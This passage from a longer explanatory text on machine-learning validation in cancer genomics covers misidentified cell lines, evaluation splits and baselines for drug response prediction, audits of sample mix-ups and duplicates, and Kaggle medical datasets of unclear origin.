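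Two samples from one person should match everywhere, but cancer cells lose and duplicate pieces of chromosomes as they grow, so laboratories usually treat samples that match by more than 80% as the same line. *Chromosomal copy number and mutational status are required to authenticate ovarian cancer* shows that this threshold can fail. Two laboratories' stocks of the ovarian line IGROV-1 matched the NCI-60 reference by 80.7% and 84.6%, but each other by only 78.1%. Their BRCA1 and BRCA2 genes had identical sequences, including the same harmful mutation, so the stocks almost certainly came from one patient, even though one had nearly four sets of chromosomes and the other had an almost normal number.

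*DNA fingerprinting of the NCI-60 cell line panel* (Lorenzi, Reinhold and colleagues, 2009) provides reference fingerprints for the lines. These fingerprints indicate that the melanoma line M14 and MDA-MB-435, which many laboratories had used as a breast cancer line, come from one patient. The ovarian line OVCAR-8 and NCI/ADR-RES, which researchers had mistaken for a drug-resistant version of the breast cancer line MCF7, come from another.

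Gene activity supports the match between NCI/ADR-RES and the ovarian line OVCAR-8. Wang, Huang and colleagues compared 59 cell lines with more than 500 tumours and found that 51 lines most resembled the cancer they were supposed to represent. NCI/ADR-RES resembled ovarian cancers more than breast cancers, and an earlier study of its chromosomes had found it very similar to OVCAR-8.

Misidentified cell lines can also produce an apparent discovery. In 2010, *High-Definition DNA Methylation Profiles from Breast and Ovarian Carcinoma Cell Lines* compared chemical marks on the DNA of several lines. The profiles of MCF-7/ADR, listed as a breast line, and NCI/ADR-RES, listed as an ovarian one, had a squared correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.06 for MCF-7/ADR and its supposed parent, MCF7. The researchers concluded that breast and ovarian cells change in similar ways when they become resistant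 to doxorubicin. But *Activating transcription factor 3 is crucial for antitumor activity* notes that MCF-7/ADR is the former name of NCI/ADR-RES, so the two samples may have been the same line. Identical profiles would have a squared correlation of 1, well above 0.63, and only a fingerprint of the cells used in the experiment could settle the question.

### The 22 lines behind the doxorubicin predictor

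Both pairs were in the training set for Duke's doxorubicin signature. Baggerly and Coombes identified the set's 22 lines by matching the posted numbers to the public NCI-60 data. M14 and MDA-MB-435 were among the 10 lines labelled resistant, and OVCAR-8 and NCI/ADR-RES were among the 12 labelled sensitive. The labels were reversed, but this doesn't affect a test within the training set.

In leave-one-out cross-validation, the model would train on M14 before predicting MDA-MB-435, and on MDA-MB-435 before predicting M14. The same would happen with the other pair. A model that recalled these four lines and guessed the other 18 would get 4 + 9 = 13 of 22 right, or 59%. The effective sample size is 22² / (18 + 2 × 4), or about 19 different patients.

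The copies could also have caused wrong predictions, because lines from one patient do not always respond alike. A laboratory produced NCI/ADR-RES by exposing cells to rising doses of doxorubicin until they could survive it. If the team had put NCI/ADR-RES and OVCAR-8 in opposite groups, recalling one would have led the model to misclassify the other.

A bigger problem becomes visible after correcting the identities of MDA-MB-435 and NCI/ADR-RES and sorting the lines by tissue:

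| Tissue | Labelled resistant | Labelled sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 7 | 0 |
| Ovary | 0 | 7 |
| Brain | 2 | 0 |
| Colon | 0 | 2 |
| Lung | 1 | 2 |
| Kidney | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 12 |

Suppose a rule assigns each left-out line the majority class of the other lines from its tissue, and guesses if there is a tie or no other line. It gets all the melanoma, ovarian, brain and colon lines right, gets one lung line wrong and guesses on three. On average it gets 19.5 of 22 right, or 89%. Removing one line from each duplicate pair hardly changes its accuracy, which becomes 17.5 of 20, or 88%.

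This does not show that the signature relied on tissue. Ring and colleagues found that tissue of origin did not seem to explain most links between genes and drugs in the panel as a whole. But in these 22 lines, a high cross-validation score would not have been evidence that the signature reflected anything other than tissue. Distinguishing melanoma from ovarian cancer also does not help to choose a drug for children with leukaemia, the patients in Duke's test set.

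### Four ways to split a drug screen

Newer models learn from many drugs at once. Their data form a table with a row for each cell line and a column for each drug. Each entry is a measure of the drug's effect on that line, often the IC50, the dose that halves the cells' survival or growth. The model predicts an entry from a description of the line, such as its gene activity, and a description of the drug, such as its chemical structure.

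If a researcher picks the test pairs of cell line and drug at random, nearly every line and drug in the test set is also in the training set, and only the combinations are new. This is a fair test of a model meant to fill gaps in an unfinished screen, but not of a model meant for new patients. For that purpose, all the measurements of a line have to be on the same side of the split. According to *MMDRP*, a 2024 study of such models, most earlier studies had not tested their models on new lines, new drugs or new types of cancer.

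This is easy to overlook because the screens are so large. In the extreme case where a model is either right or wrong about a whole cell line, CTRP's 400,000 curves provide at most 886 patients' worth of evidence about its accuracy on new patients.

Bernett, Iversen and colleagues (2026), in *Critical evaluation of drug response prediction models with DrEval*, built a common test for these models and ran it on the second version of CTRP. They included simple models, three published ones and rules that predict only averages. They divided the data in four ways:

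| Kept out of training | Practical question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs of line and drug | Can the model complete a screen? | The neural network DIPK had a correlation of 0.91 overall and 0.56 within each drug |
| Whole cell lines | Will it work for a new patient? | The best model explained 19% of the variation left after subtracting averages |
| Whole tissues | Will it work for another type of cancer? | Every model explained less than 8% of that variation |
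| Whole drugs | Will it work for a new compound? | No model did significantly better than the averages |

On unseen lines, no model beat a carefully tuned random forest, a standard method that averages many decision trees. The correlation between its predictions and what remained after subtracting the averages was 0.43 on unseen lines and 0.29 on unseen tissues. Part of its apparent success with new lines therefore came from having seen other lines of the same tissue. Bernett and colleagues note that they tuned the neural networks less thoroughly than the simpler models, so the networks might do somewhat better with more tuning.

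### What a drug's average effect can score

Bernett and colleagues subtracted averages because some drugs kill cells at doses thousands of times lower than others do. A rule that predicts each drug's average IC50 for every line ignores all differences between the lines, but it explained 67.5% of the variation in the random split. Adding each line's average raised this to 73.6%.

In an invented example, three drugs are each tested on three cell lines. Their IC50 values on a logarithmic scale are 1, 2 and 3 for the first drug, 5, 6 and 7 for the second, and 9, 10 and 11 for the third. Predicting each drug's mean (2, 6 or 10) for every line gives a correlation of 0.97 with the true values, although the predictions do not differ between lines. In general, the correlation for this rule is the square root of the share of variation that lies between drugs. In CTRP that share is 0.675, so the correlation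 is 0.82.

Codicè, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *The specification game*, showed how this misleads researchers who test on unseen lines. They used 172,114 measurements of 948 lines and 223 drugs from another large screen, Genomics of Drug Sensitivity in Cancer (GDSC). They scored each model on all the test data together, then separately within each drug:

| Model, tested on unseen lines | Correlation overall | Correlation within each drug |
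|---|---|---|
| Drug's average IC50 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Their network, without any data on the lines | 0.85 | 0 |
| Their network, with gene and protein data | 0.87 | 0.33 |

A doctor needs the second column to judge which patients will respond to a given drug. Adding the biological data raised the within-drug correlation from nothing to 0.33, which is a modest but real ability. The overall correlation barely changed. By that measure, the network that had no data on the cell lines would also have ranked alongside two published models, which scored only slightly below 0.87.

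Other groups have found the same pattern. *Overcoming limitations in current measures of drug response* reports that IC50 profiles are highly correlated even between unrelated lines, such as a bladder cancer line and a brain tumour line. Tran and Klau ran their own baseline tests in *Drug response prediction* and concluded that models learn little or no meaningful biology or chemistry from the cell line and drug data.

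When the test drugs are new but the cell lines are not, a model can score well within each drug by learning which lines are generally sensitive to drugs. Codicè and colleagues found that predicting each line's average effect gave a within-drug correlation of about 0.50 on new drugs. They therefore recommend scoring within each drug when the lines are new, and within each line when the drugs are new.

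### Predictions for new drugs

For new drugs, the IC50 can also be predicted partly from the doses that laboratories chose to test. Laboratories choose each drug's dose range from what they already know about it, so the highest dose tested is a clue to the drug's strength. When Codicè and colleagues used that dose as the prediction, its overall correlation with the IC50 was 0.61, higher than that of any of the models. Adding it as an input to their own network raised the network's correlation from about 0.36 to 0.60. Software had also estimated 62% of the IC50 values in GDSC by extending a curve beyond the highest dose tested. Codicè and colleagues recommend predicting the area under the dose–response curve instead, which depends less on the choice of doses.

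Heo (2026), in *Training distribution determines the ceiling of drug-blind cancer sensitivity prediction*, found that a simple model with no drug information reached a within-drug correlation of 0.645 on new drugs. Adding the drugs' chemical structure, known targets or effects on gene activity raised the correlation by at most 0.001. Random numbers in place of the chemical structure raised it by the same amount.

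Heo got large gains by training only on drugs that work in the same way. For seven drugs that block EGFR, a protein that drives some lung cancers, the within-drug correlation rose from 0.425 to 0.799. Lines with a mutated EGFR gene were also more sensitive to these drugs, which fits what doctors know about the mutation, so the model had probably learned some biology. But the same lines were in the training and test sets, so the model had already been trained on each line's responses to six similar drugs. The result therefore does not show that the model would work for a new patient.

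Heo also reconstructed how one published model, PASO, had reached a correlation of 0.745 on new drugs. PASO's code kept the version of the neural network that scored best on the test set during training, which added 0.04. Reporting the best of ten test groups instead of the average added another 0.20. Without these two choices, the correlation was about 0.51. Heo cites an audit by Asiaee, Strauch and colleagues, including Coombes, that confirmed leakage in 23 of 32 methods for predicting drug response.

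### Separate screens that share their lines

Testing a model on a second large screen is not fully external validation, because the large screens draw on the same stock of cell lines, which researchers everywhere order from the same few collections. *GCNPath*, a 2026 study, found 374 lines and 18 drugs with usable IC50 values in both GDSC and the Cancer Cell Line Encyclopedia (CCLE).

Partin, Vasanthakumari and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking community drug response prediction models*, trained seven models on each of five screens and tested them on the other four. They measured accuracy by R², the share of variation that the predictions explain. Always predicting the overall average gives an R² of 0, and anything worse gives a negative value. Within a single screen, five of the seven models had an average R² between 0.75 and 0.79. Scores dropped sharply across screens. UNO, one of the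 best models, reached 0.63 when trained on CTRP and tested on CCLE, and 0.44 when tested on the smaller gCSI screen. When UNO was trained on gCSI, which has only 16 drugs, and tested on CTRP, its R² was −1.41.

Even the better of these results do not come from independent data. The models were tested on the whole of the second screen, including the lines and drugs they had trained on. All five screens also took their gene data from one source, so a shared line had the same gene readings in the training and test sets. UNO's score on a second screen had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the share of that screen's drugs it had already seen, and 0.83 with the share of lines. Part of this may be due to the size of the training screen, since a larger screen covers more of the others and is also better to learn from. But a model that memorized how strong each shared drug was would produce the same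 pattern.

Bernett and colleagues avoided some of this overlap by testing on lines left out of training. Their models still did considerably worse on other screens than on CTRP, even on two that used the same source of gene data. For those two, the remaining difference was how the laboratories had measured the drugs' effects.

### Do GDSC and CCLE agree?

Since 2013, researchers have disagreed about whether the laboratories measure the same thing. That year, Haibe-Kains and colleagues reported that GDSC and CCLE gave inconsistent results for the same drugs and cell lines. They also found poor agreement between the genes that predicted drug response in each screen. In 2015, the teams behind the two screens replied that the agreement was reasonable and that both screens led to similar predictors.

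The original critics, Safikhani, El-Hachem and colleagues, examined the code behind that reply in *Assessment of pharmacogenomic agreement* (2016). In one analysis, the teams had used GDSC's mutation data for both screens. In another, they had used CCLE's genomic data for both and compared the IC50 from one screen with the area under the curve from the other. Sharing the genomic data removes one source of disagreement, so the predictors from the two screens will look more alike than if each team had used its own measurements.

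The two sides also disagreed about how to judge whether the screens agreed. Of the 15 drugs in both screens, 8 had a correlation above 0.5 for the IC50 and 6 for the area under the curve. The teams called a correlation above 0.5 reasonable and reported that 67% of the drugs they could evaluate agreed by at least one measure. Safikhani and colleagues objected that adding more measures would eventually bring that figure to 100%. They used a standard of 0.8, taken from guidelines on agreement between laboratories, and only nilotinib met it.

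The teams blamed differences in laboratory methods for the imperfect match. This is probably part of the reason, but when GDSC tested two drugs at two of its own sites with the same method, the correlations between the sites were only 0.57 and 0.39. A screen can still be useful when the correlation is low. If a drug kills only a handful of lines, two screens can both identify them but disagree about the order of the others, because the differences among those are mostly noise.

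This noise limits what any model can score. If two screens measure the same true effect with independent errors of equal size, and their results correlate at *c*, then a perfect predictor of that effect would correlate at √*c* with each screen. For *c* = 0.5, that is 0.71. Heo found an average correlation of 0.75 between two versions of GDSC for nine drugs, and treats this as the highest score a model can reach. Under the assumptions above, the limit would be 0.87. A model that exceeds the limit on one screen has probably learned that screen's errors, and will lose the advantage on another.

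### From cell lines to patients

Models built on cell lines have had some success with patients. *Preclinical-to-clinical Anti-cancer Drug Response Prediction and Biomarker Identification Using TINDL* describes a model trained on GDSC cell lines that predicted how patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas would respond to 14 drugs. It separated responders from non-responders for most of the drugs, although its training data included no patient outcomes. Testing on patients is much more independent than testing on another cell-line screen.

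Such tests often combine patients with different cancers, and some cancers respond to a drug far more often than others. Suppose 50 patients have a cancer that responds in 80% of cases and 50 have one that responds in 20%. A model that only recognises the type of cancer has an AUC of 0.80 across all 100 patients but 0.5 within each type. The doctor already knows the type, so the model adds nothing. *Training Strategy Optimization to Mitigate Shortcut Learning in Pan-Cancer Drug Response Prediction* (2026) found that accuracy across all cancers together can differ significantly from accuracy within one type when models trained on cell lines are applied to patients.

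Patient test sets are also small. TINDL's developers required only 20 patients per drug. *A multi-task domain-adapted model to predict chemotherapy response from mutations* used 203 patient-drug pairs for three drugs, in three overlapping test sets of 82 to 90 pairs. Results from 90 pairs would be about as uncertain as those of the invented predictor tested on 100 Houston patients.

As an intermediate step, Bernett and colleagues applied models trained on CTRP to leukaemia cells taken directly from patients and to patients' breast tumours grown in mice. The scores fell even further than they had between screens, though some models did better than a rule based on averages on the breast cancer samples.

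Even in these samples, the label was cell death in the laboratory, not the patient's recovery. A drug that kills a tumour's cells in a dish may not reach the tumour in sufficient quantity, or may harm healthy tissue at the dose required. Bernett and colleagues therefore caution that accurate predictions of cell survival would not translate directly into treatment recommendations.

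## Swapped and duplicated samples: what audits of genomic data find

A laboratory can check a doubtful cell line by comparing the line's DNA with a reference fingerprint. Public archives of patients' tumours rarely include such fingerprints, so auditors look for contradictions within the data. For example, a sample recorded as a man's may show gene activity typical of a woman, or two patients from different countries may have identical readings.

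### Recorded sex against gene activity

The simplest audit uses genes that are active in only one sex. Women's cells switch off one of their two X chromosomes with the gene *XIST*, which is silent in men. The genes *RPS4Y1* and *KDM5D* are on the Y chromosome, which women do not have. If a sample recorded as male has high *XIST* activity and no activity from the Y chromosome genes, it is probably mislabelled, because the genetic conditions that could explain this pattern are rare.

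After two of four Parkinson's disease datasets failed this check, Toker, Feng and colleagues (2016) ran it on 70 public datasets that included both sexes, with 4,160 samples in total (*Whose sample is it anyway?*). In each dataset, a program sorted the samples into two groups by the activity of the three genes alone, and the researchers compared the groups with the recorded sex. They set aside 34 samples with ambiguous readings, most of them from cancers, which can change the activity of *XIST*.

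The recorded sex did not match the genes for 83 samples (2%). These samples came from 32 of the 70 datasets (46%), an average of between two and three per affected dataset. Toker and colleagues estimated with 99% confidence that at least 33% of all such studies contain an error of this kind.

Some of these errors could have arisen when researchers uploaded their data to the archive, in which case the original studies would be unaffected. Toker and colleagues therefore looked up the 29 publications behind the affected datasets. The 12 that listed each sample gave the same contradictory sex as the archive. They found no clear case in which the upload was the only problem.

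A clerk may also have recorded the patient's sex wrongly, which is much less serious for a clinical predictor than a swapped tube. A swapped tube attaches one patient's outcome to another's readings, but a wrong entry for sex does not. Four studies of brain tissue helped to separate the two explanations, because the laboratories had received RNA from the same collection of people. One study had one mismatch and another had five. The mismatches involved different people, whose samples were correct in the other studies, so the clinical records were probably right and the samples had been mixed up.

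Other audits give similar figures. Lohr and colleagues combined a sex check with a search for duplicates and found errors in 40% of 45 datasets covering 4,913 patients, according to Grinberg's *Highlight report* (2015). *Large-scale labeling and assessment of sex bias in publicly available expression data* extended the sex check to many more types of chip and to RNA sequencing. It estimates that 2% of human samples are labelled with the wrong sex and that 52% of human studies contain at least one such sample.

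Samples are still being mislabelled. The *Consensus Pituitary Atlas*, a 2026 collection of mouse pituitary data, corrected the recorded sex of five samples. Two of them came from a publication on how a high-fat diet affects males and females differently.

### Swaps that the sex check misses

This check can detect a swap only if the two patients differ in sex. If a share *p* of the patients are men, two patients picked at random differ in sex with a probability of about 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is 50% when the sexes are equally common and 32% when 80% of the patients are men. The probability is zero in ovarian and prostate cancer and close to zero in breast cancer, so the check can detect few or no swaps in some of the diseases with the most published signatures.

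A balanced dataset with one random swap therefore passes the check half the time, and one with three random swaps passes about one time in eight. If all the mismatches that Toker and colleagues found were random swaps, the real share of swapped samples would be at least 4%, twice the share they found. This doubling does not apply to mistakes in recording sex, because the check finds nearly all of them. The true rate of swaps in these datasets is unknown, but 4% is a sensible working figure if most of the mismatches came from the laboratory.

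### Matching a sample to a person's DNA

When a study has measured both DNA and gene activity, auditors can also find swaps between two men or two women. Some common DNA variants strongly affect the activity of a nearby gene. For example, a gene's activity might be about 2 in people without the variant, 5 in people with one copy and 8 in people with two. An auditor who sees a reading of 7.8 can guess that the person has two copies and check this against the DNA record.

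A match on one gene is weak evidence that two samples came from the same person. If a quarter of people have no copies of the gene, half have one and a quarter have two, two strangers will match 37.5% of the time. With ten independent genes of this kind, two strangers will match on all ten only about once in 18,000 pairs. Real readings are noisier, so programs need more genes. A sample that doesn't match its own DNA record but closely matches someone else's probably came from that other person.

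MixupMapper, a program that Westra, Franke and colleagues published in 2011, predicts each person's gene activity from their DNA and then looks for samples that match another person's prediction better. It works when both swapped samples are part of the study. *reGenotyper* points out that MixupMapper cannot trace a sample that came from outside the study, or one that a laboratory accidentally measured twice.

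*Calling Sample Mix-Ups in Cancer Population Studies* gives an example from HapMap, an international survey of human genetic variation. A program called MixupMapper had found one mix-up in these data. A newer program, BADGER, also flagged one of the four chips for a person of European descent. That chip's readings were identical to those of a Yoruba person from Nigeria. The other three chips matched the person's DNA, which may be why MixupMapper missed the fourth.

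In *Identification and Correction of Sample Mix-Ups in Expression Genetic Data*, Broman, Keller and colleagues (2015) predicted DNA variants from gene activity, using more than 500 mice and measurements from six tissues. They found that 18% of the samples in the DNA data were mixed up. Measuring several tissues makes it easier to locate a mistake. If all of a mouse's tissues agree with one another but not with its DNA record, the DNA record is probably wrong.

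One handling error can mislabel many samples. *Sample mix-ups in datasets from large studies are more common* (Simply Statistics, 2012) recounts a case from a talk by Broman, in which someone filling a plate had apparently skipped a sample and carried on, shifting more than 50 labels by one place. A stray spreadsheet row had shifted Duke's gene names in a similar way.

Auditors can also compare DNA variants directly between two assays, because RNA sequencing reads contain many of a person's variants. *Molecular states during acute COVID-19 reveal distinct etiologies of long-term sequelae* compared the variants in each RNA sample with those in the patients' sequenced genomes, and also checked sex. When a sample could still belong to either of two patients, the study looked for a sample whose protein levels did not fit those from the patient's other visits. It discarded any sample that could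 not be assigned.

*RNA2HLA* uses only RNA to check whether samples recorded as one person's have the same HLA type, which is set by a group of immune genes that vary greatly between people. It found mislabelled samples in two of the four published studies used to test it. In one of these, 80 healthy volunteers had swallowed a bacterium that causes paratyphoid fever and then given blood several times. Six samples were assigned to the wrong person, and two of them were in the data behind a published diagnostic signature.

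### From under 1% to about 20%

The best-organised studies have error rates below 2%. *Large scale proteomic studies create novel privacy considerations* matched people's blood proteins to their genomes in a large US study of chronic lung disease, and 18 of 5,132 protein profiles (0.35%) did not match. Repeated visits helped to explain 12 of these. In eight, the patient's blood matched the same wrong genome at several visits, so the DNA sample was probably mislabelled. In the other four, only one visit's profile failed to match, which suggests that two patients' blood samples were swapped that day. The remaining six patients had only one profile each, so nobody could tell which sample was wrong.

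At the other extreme, *SMAP is a pipeline for sample matching in proteogenomics* reports that about 20% of a set of 288 protein samples were mislabelled. This figure and the 18% in mice come from single studies, and researchers are more likely to write about badly mixed-up datasets, so a few per cent is a better guide to an ordinary research dataset. None of these figures describes hospital laboratories, which follow their own procedures for labelling specimens.

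### Copies in public archives

Duplicates are easiest to find when somebody has uploaded the same raw file twice. Sheng, Shyr and Chen (2014) describe *DupChecker*, a program that computes a short code from each file's contents. Identical files always get the same code, and different files almost never share one.

Three public colon cancer datasets, two from a laboratory in Australia and one from an institute in the United States, contained many of the same samples. In one Australian dataset, 64 of the 74 samples had exact copies among the other two datasets, as did 231 of 290 in the second Australian dataset and 167 of 244 in the American one. The copies could not be identified by name because each had its own archive number. In 24 breast cancer datasets with 5,203 files, 696 files came from 348 originals.

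A team could easily train a predictor on the two Australian datasets and present the American one as external validation, but 68% of the test samples would then be copies of training samples. By the earlier formula for duplicates, a model with a true accuracy of 0.60 that had memorised its training data would score 0.87.

*Uncovering hidden duplicated content in public transcriptomics data* reports that duplication also affected about 14% of the data collected for Bgee, a database of gene activity in different species. Some experiments appeared in the archives twice, in whole or in part, and some chips appeared in several experiments.

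Comparing file codes does not detect a specimen that was measured twice, whether by one laboratory or two, because the readings are never exactly equal. It also fails if the archive holds only processed readings, since two teams may have processed the same file differently. In *The Doppelganger Effect*, Waldron, Riester and colleagues (2016) developed a program for these cases, doppelgangR, which calculates the correlation between the gene readings of every pair of samples and flags the pairs with unusually high values.

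Two measurements of one tumour may differ noticeably, so doppelgangR compares each correlation with the others between the same datasets instead of using a fixed cut-off, such as the 0.9999 with which Baggerly and Coombes could match the Duke columns. It also removes batch effects, because differences between laboratories make copies look less alike. Bioconductor's *doppelgangR vignette*, a guide to the software, gives an example with two ovarian cancer datasets from one Japanese group. The program flagged 43 pairs after batch correction and 4 without it.

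Waldron and colleagues screened thousands of ovarian, breast, bladder and colorectal tumours from dozens of datasets and found probable duplicates among more than half of the studies. Some of the copies came from different continents, different types of chip or publications years apart, and some were within The Cancer Genome Atlas. The duplicates are only probable because a high correlation cannot always distinguish a copy from a different patient with similar gene activity. The test suits cancers whose gene activity varies a lot between patients, and would be less reliable for tissue where it varies little.

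### Ovarian cancer survival with shared patients

The vignette also uses the Japanese datasets to test how much shared patients matter. It builds a survival model on the smaller dataset and applies it to the larger one. The model gives each gene a plus sign if higher activity went with earlier death among the training patients and a minus sign if it went with later death, then adds up the signed readings. The vignette then splits the test patients at the median score and calculates the hazard ratio, which compares the death rates of the two halves. A ratio of 1 means the score has no predictive value.

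The next step is to delete the shared patients from the test set one at a time and recalculate the hazard ratio after each deletion. Plotting the ratio against the share of copies then shows how much of the model's apparent success depended on them. According to the vignette and Waldron and colleagues, hidden copies in both sets can substantially inflate estimates of accuracy.

Even a model this crude can classify copies of its training patients more accurately than new patients. Suppose there are 100 training patients, half of whom die early, and 1,000 independent genes that have nothing to do with survival. Each patient slightly influences whether each gene gets a plus or a minus, and these influences add up over 1,000 genes. The score would put about 99% of copied patients on the correct side of the cut-off but only half of new ones. With 100 such genes, it would still place 79% of the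 copies correctly. Real genes rise and fall together, so thousands of them carry far fewer independent patterns, and the effect in real data is smaller.

Deleting the copies also leaves a smaller test set, so the hazard ratio estimated from it is less certain. As with the near-identical medical photographs, the shared patients' outcomes may have been easier or harder to predict than those of the rest.

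### A contest to find planted errors

In September 2018 the US National Cancer Institute and the FDA launched a public contest to find mislabelled samples. Boja, Težak and colleagues (2018) announced it in *Right data for right patient*, citing concern that mix-ups could lead to patients receiving the wrong treatment. Yoo, Shi and colleagues (2021) report the results in *A community effort to identify and correct mislabeled samples in proteogenomic studies*.

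The organisers started with 181 colorectal tumours that had clinical records, RNA readings and protein readings. To begin with clean data, they removed 19 tumours whose RNA and protein readings did not fit together well. They then drew a training set and a test set of 80 tumours each and planted errors in 20 samples of each set:

- In the clinical records, they swapped two pairs of patients, always a man with a woman.
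- In the protein data, they replaced one sample with a copy of another, swapped two pairs, and moved three samples along by one place.
- In the RNA data, they planted the same mixture of eight errors in other samples.

Teams knew which samples were wrong in the training set and had to find the errors in the test set. The contest scored teams by F1, which is 1 for a perfect program and combines the share of flagged samples that are really wrong with the share of wrong samples that are flagged. If a program flags 10 samples, 8 of them correctly, and there are 12 wrong samples in all, the shares are 0.80 and 0.67 and the F1 is 0.73.

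In the first round, the 52 teams had only the clinical and protein data and had to find the samples where the two did not match. Their scores ranged from 0 to about 0.8. Predicting a patient's sex is harder from proteins than from RNA, because protein measurements cover few genes on the sex chromosomes. In the next round, the teams also had the RNA data and had to identify which measurement was wrong and which patient it came from. Scores ranged from 0.1 to 0.99. The third kind of data helped the best teams a lot, because they could identify the wrong measurement as the one that did not match the other two.

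Yoo and colleagues then ran the three best methods on 50 versions of the data. Two averaged about 0.9. The third fell to 0.66, below the 0.68 of the organisers' simple method. This was mainly because its team had inspected the samples by eye during the contest and could not automate that step. The organisers and winners combined the best parts into a program called COSMO. On 50 simulated kidney cancer datasets with varying numbers of errors, its median F1 was 0.99.

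These scores probably flatter the program. The organisers had removed the tumours whose measurements fitted together badly, which are the hardest to match, and had planted swaps only between patients who differed in sex or in a common tumour feature. The contest's training and test sets also came from the same data, as Yoo and colleagues acknowledge. Real datasets offer a less tidy test:

| Dataset | Mix-ups that COSMO found |
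|---|---|
| Lung tumours, before quality control | 4 pairs swapped in the protein data |
| Kidney tumours, before quality control | 3 samples exchanged in the protein data |
| Breast tumours from The Cancer Genome Atlas | 8 pairs swapped in the microarray data |
| 371 cancer cell lines | None |
| 62 lines grown from human immune cells | 1 pair swapped in the RNA data and 1 possible duplicate |
| Livers of 192 mice | 9 pairs swapped |

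Other researchers had already found the errors in the lung, kidney and breast tumours, so COSMO's agreement with them supports the method. The errors in the immune-cell lines and mouse livers were new, and the mouse study's team confirmed them. COSMO can also be wrong. On the 288 badly mixed-up protein samples, it agreed with *SMAP is a pipeline for sample matching in proteogenomics* on 94% of the samples, but it reassigned four that SMAP had left where they were.

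### The effect of a mix-up on a score

Random mix-ups mostly hide real patterns. In the lung data, four swaps gave eight of 107 samples the wrong protein profile. After Yoo and colleagues corrected them, the number of proteins that differed significantly between men's and women's tumours rose from 160 to 584, though only two of the swaps involved a man and a woman. Correcting another single swap, between a tumour full of immune cells and one with few, yielded about a fifth more proteins that distinguished the two kinds of tumour.

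A predictor built on such data would tend to be worse than it could have been. Its test score would also fall, but only slightly, because a swap creates a wrong label only if the two patients had different outcomes. In a test set like Houston's, with 15 responders among 100 patients, about 26% of random pairs do. If 4% of the samples carried another patient's outcome, about 1% of the labels would be wrong, and the invented predictor's measured accuracy would fall from 77% to 76.6%. Even with 20% of the samples mixed up, it would be about 75%.

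For anyone who reads a high score in a published paper, duplicates are therefore a greater danger than random swaps.

### Wrong outcomes on the right samples

None of these tests can find a wrong outcome recorded for a correctly identified sample. If someone sorts the treatment-response column of a spreadsheet without sorting the other columns, the responses are matched to the wrong patients, but the recorded sex still fits the genes, the RNA still fits the DNA, and no sample appears twice. According to the Office of Research Integrity, Potti reversed 24 doxorubicin outcomes, and these would also have passed every test.

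Matching two assays also misses mistakes made before the laboratory divided the specimen. If a technician takes both DNA and RNA from a mislabelled tube, the two will match each other. The sex check would catch about half of these mistakes in a dataset balanced by sex, and comparison with a fresh blood sample from the patient would catch nearly all of them.

COSMO tests some clinical labels by predicting them from the molecular data and flagging disagreements. This works for sex and for microsatellite instability, which results from faulty DNA repair in some bowel cancers, because both leave strong traces in the data. Drug response usually leaves a much weaker trace, and the predictor being tested is meant to find it. A team that used its own predictor to flag suspicious responses and then corrected only those would introduce the bias of discrepant analysis.

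## Published models built on data of unknown origin

An auditor can check a tumour sample against the patient's own DNA, but has to rely on provenance to judge whether a spreadsheet of ages, weights and blood sugar readings describes real patients. Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, examined two popular spreadsheets of this kind and found no reliable record of where either came from.

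Both files, one on stroke and the other on diabetes, are on Kaggle, a Google-owned site where users share datasets and enter machine learning competitions. Gibson and colleagues scored each file on nine items from the TRIPOD+AI guideline, including when, where, why and how the data were collected. Both files scored zero, according to QUT (2026), the Australian university where three of the four researchers work.

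*В популярных медицинских наборах данных нашли признаки ненадёжности* (Хусаинов, 2026), a Russian news report on the study, includes the uploaders' descriptions of the data. The person who posted the stroke file kept its source private and asked people to use it for education, not research. The diabetes uploader said the data came from the electronic records of several healthcare providers but declined to name them. The stroke file does not separate strokes caused by a clot from those caused by bleeding, and the diabetes file does not separate type 1 from type 2.

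### 125 papers from two files

Gibson and colleagues found 653 publications and teaching materials that mentioned the files. After they excluded conference abstracts, theses, preprints and other unsuitable items, 125 peer-reviewed papers with clinical predictors remained. Of these, 103 used the stroke file, 20 used the diabetes file and one used both. The remaining paper was a stroke paper that a journal had already retracted.

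Together the papers supplied only about 7% of the provenance information that the guideline asks for. Some named a source that the file does not give. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* lists incompatible claims about the origin of the same stroke table, including clinics in Bangladesh, clinical volunteers, the World Health Organization and the consulting firm McKinsey. Adrian Barnett, a statistician on the team, thinks most of the authors were lying, though some may have copied an earlier paper's description in good faith.

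The researchers chose these two files because they were popular and their origin was unclear. The 125 papers therefore show how widely two doubtful files were used, but they can't be used to estimate how many clinical predictors rest on such data.

### Odd patterns in the records

The stroke file has 5,110 records and 12 columns. Only 0.3% of its values are missing, nearly all of them in the body mass index (BMI) column. Real medical records usually have gaps in many columns, because doctors do not order every test for every patient. No patient in the file is older than 82, and the pattern of glucose readings changes abruptly after a certain group of patient numbers.

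Each of these oddities could have an innocent cause, such as a study excluding people over 82 or a hospital replacing its glucose meters. There is no documentation to confirm or rule out such causes.

The diabetes file has exactly 100,000 records, and 6,939 of its rows are complete repeats. Nearly 30,000 records have a BMI between 27 and 28, possibly because somebody filled in missing entries with the average. Glucose and HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over two to three months, each take no more than 18 different values, which makes it more likely that two different people have identical rows.

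By the earlier formula for duplicates, repeated rows making up 7% of a test set would inflate the score of a model with a true accuracy of 0.90 by at most 0.7 percentage points. The repeats matter more as a sign that something happened to the data that nobody recorded. Gibson and colleagues suspect that someone simulated or altered the records, but say they cannot prove it.

### Why a held-out test cannot expose an invented file

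Suppose somebody invents 10,000 patients and assigns a stroke to 90% of those over 65 and 10% of the rest. A model trained on 8,000 of them will learn to predict a stroke for everyone over 65 and nobody else. It will be right for about 90% of the other 2,000 because the same rule generated them. The test measures how well the model learned that rule. If the model's predictions are right for only 60% of real patients, testing it on invented ones cannot reveal this, however the data are split.

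The usual safeguards do not help either. Cross-validation also gives 90%, and a larger test set narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number. Shuffling the labels does not distinguish an invented link between age and stroke from a real one, just as it could not expose batch effects. Testing on a second file does not help if that file is a copy of the first.

Real records with no dates cause a related problem. Blood sugar often rises after a stroke. If some patients' glucose was measured after their stroke, a model could use the rise to recognise strokes that had already happened, which does not help prevent them. A random split puts such records in both the training and test sets, so the test score again looks sound.

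### A stroke predictor that found no strokes

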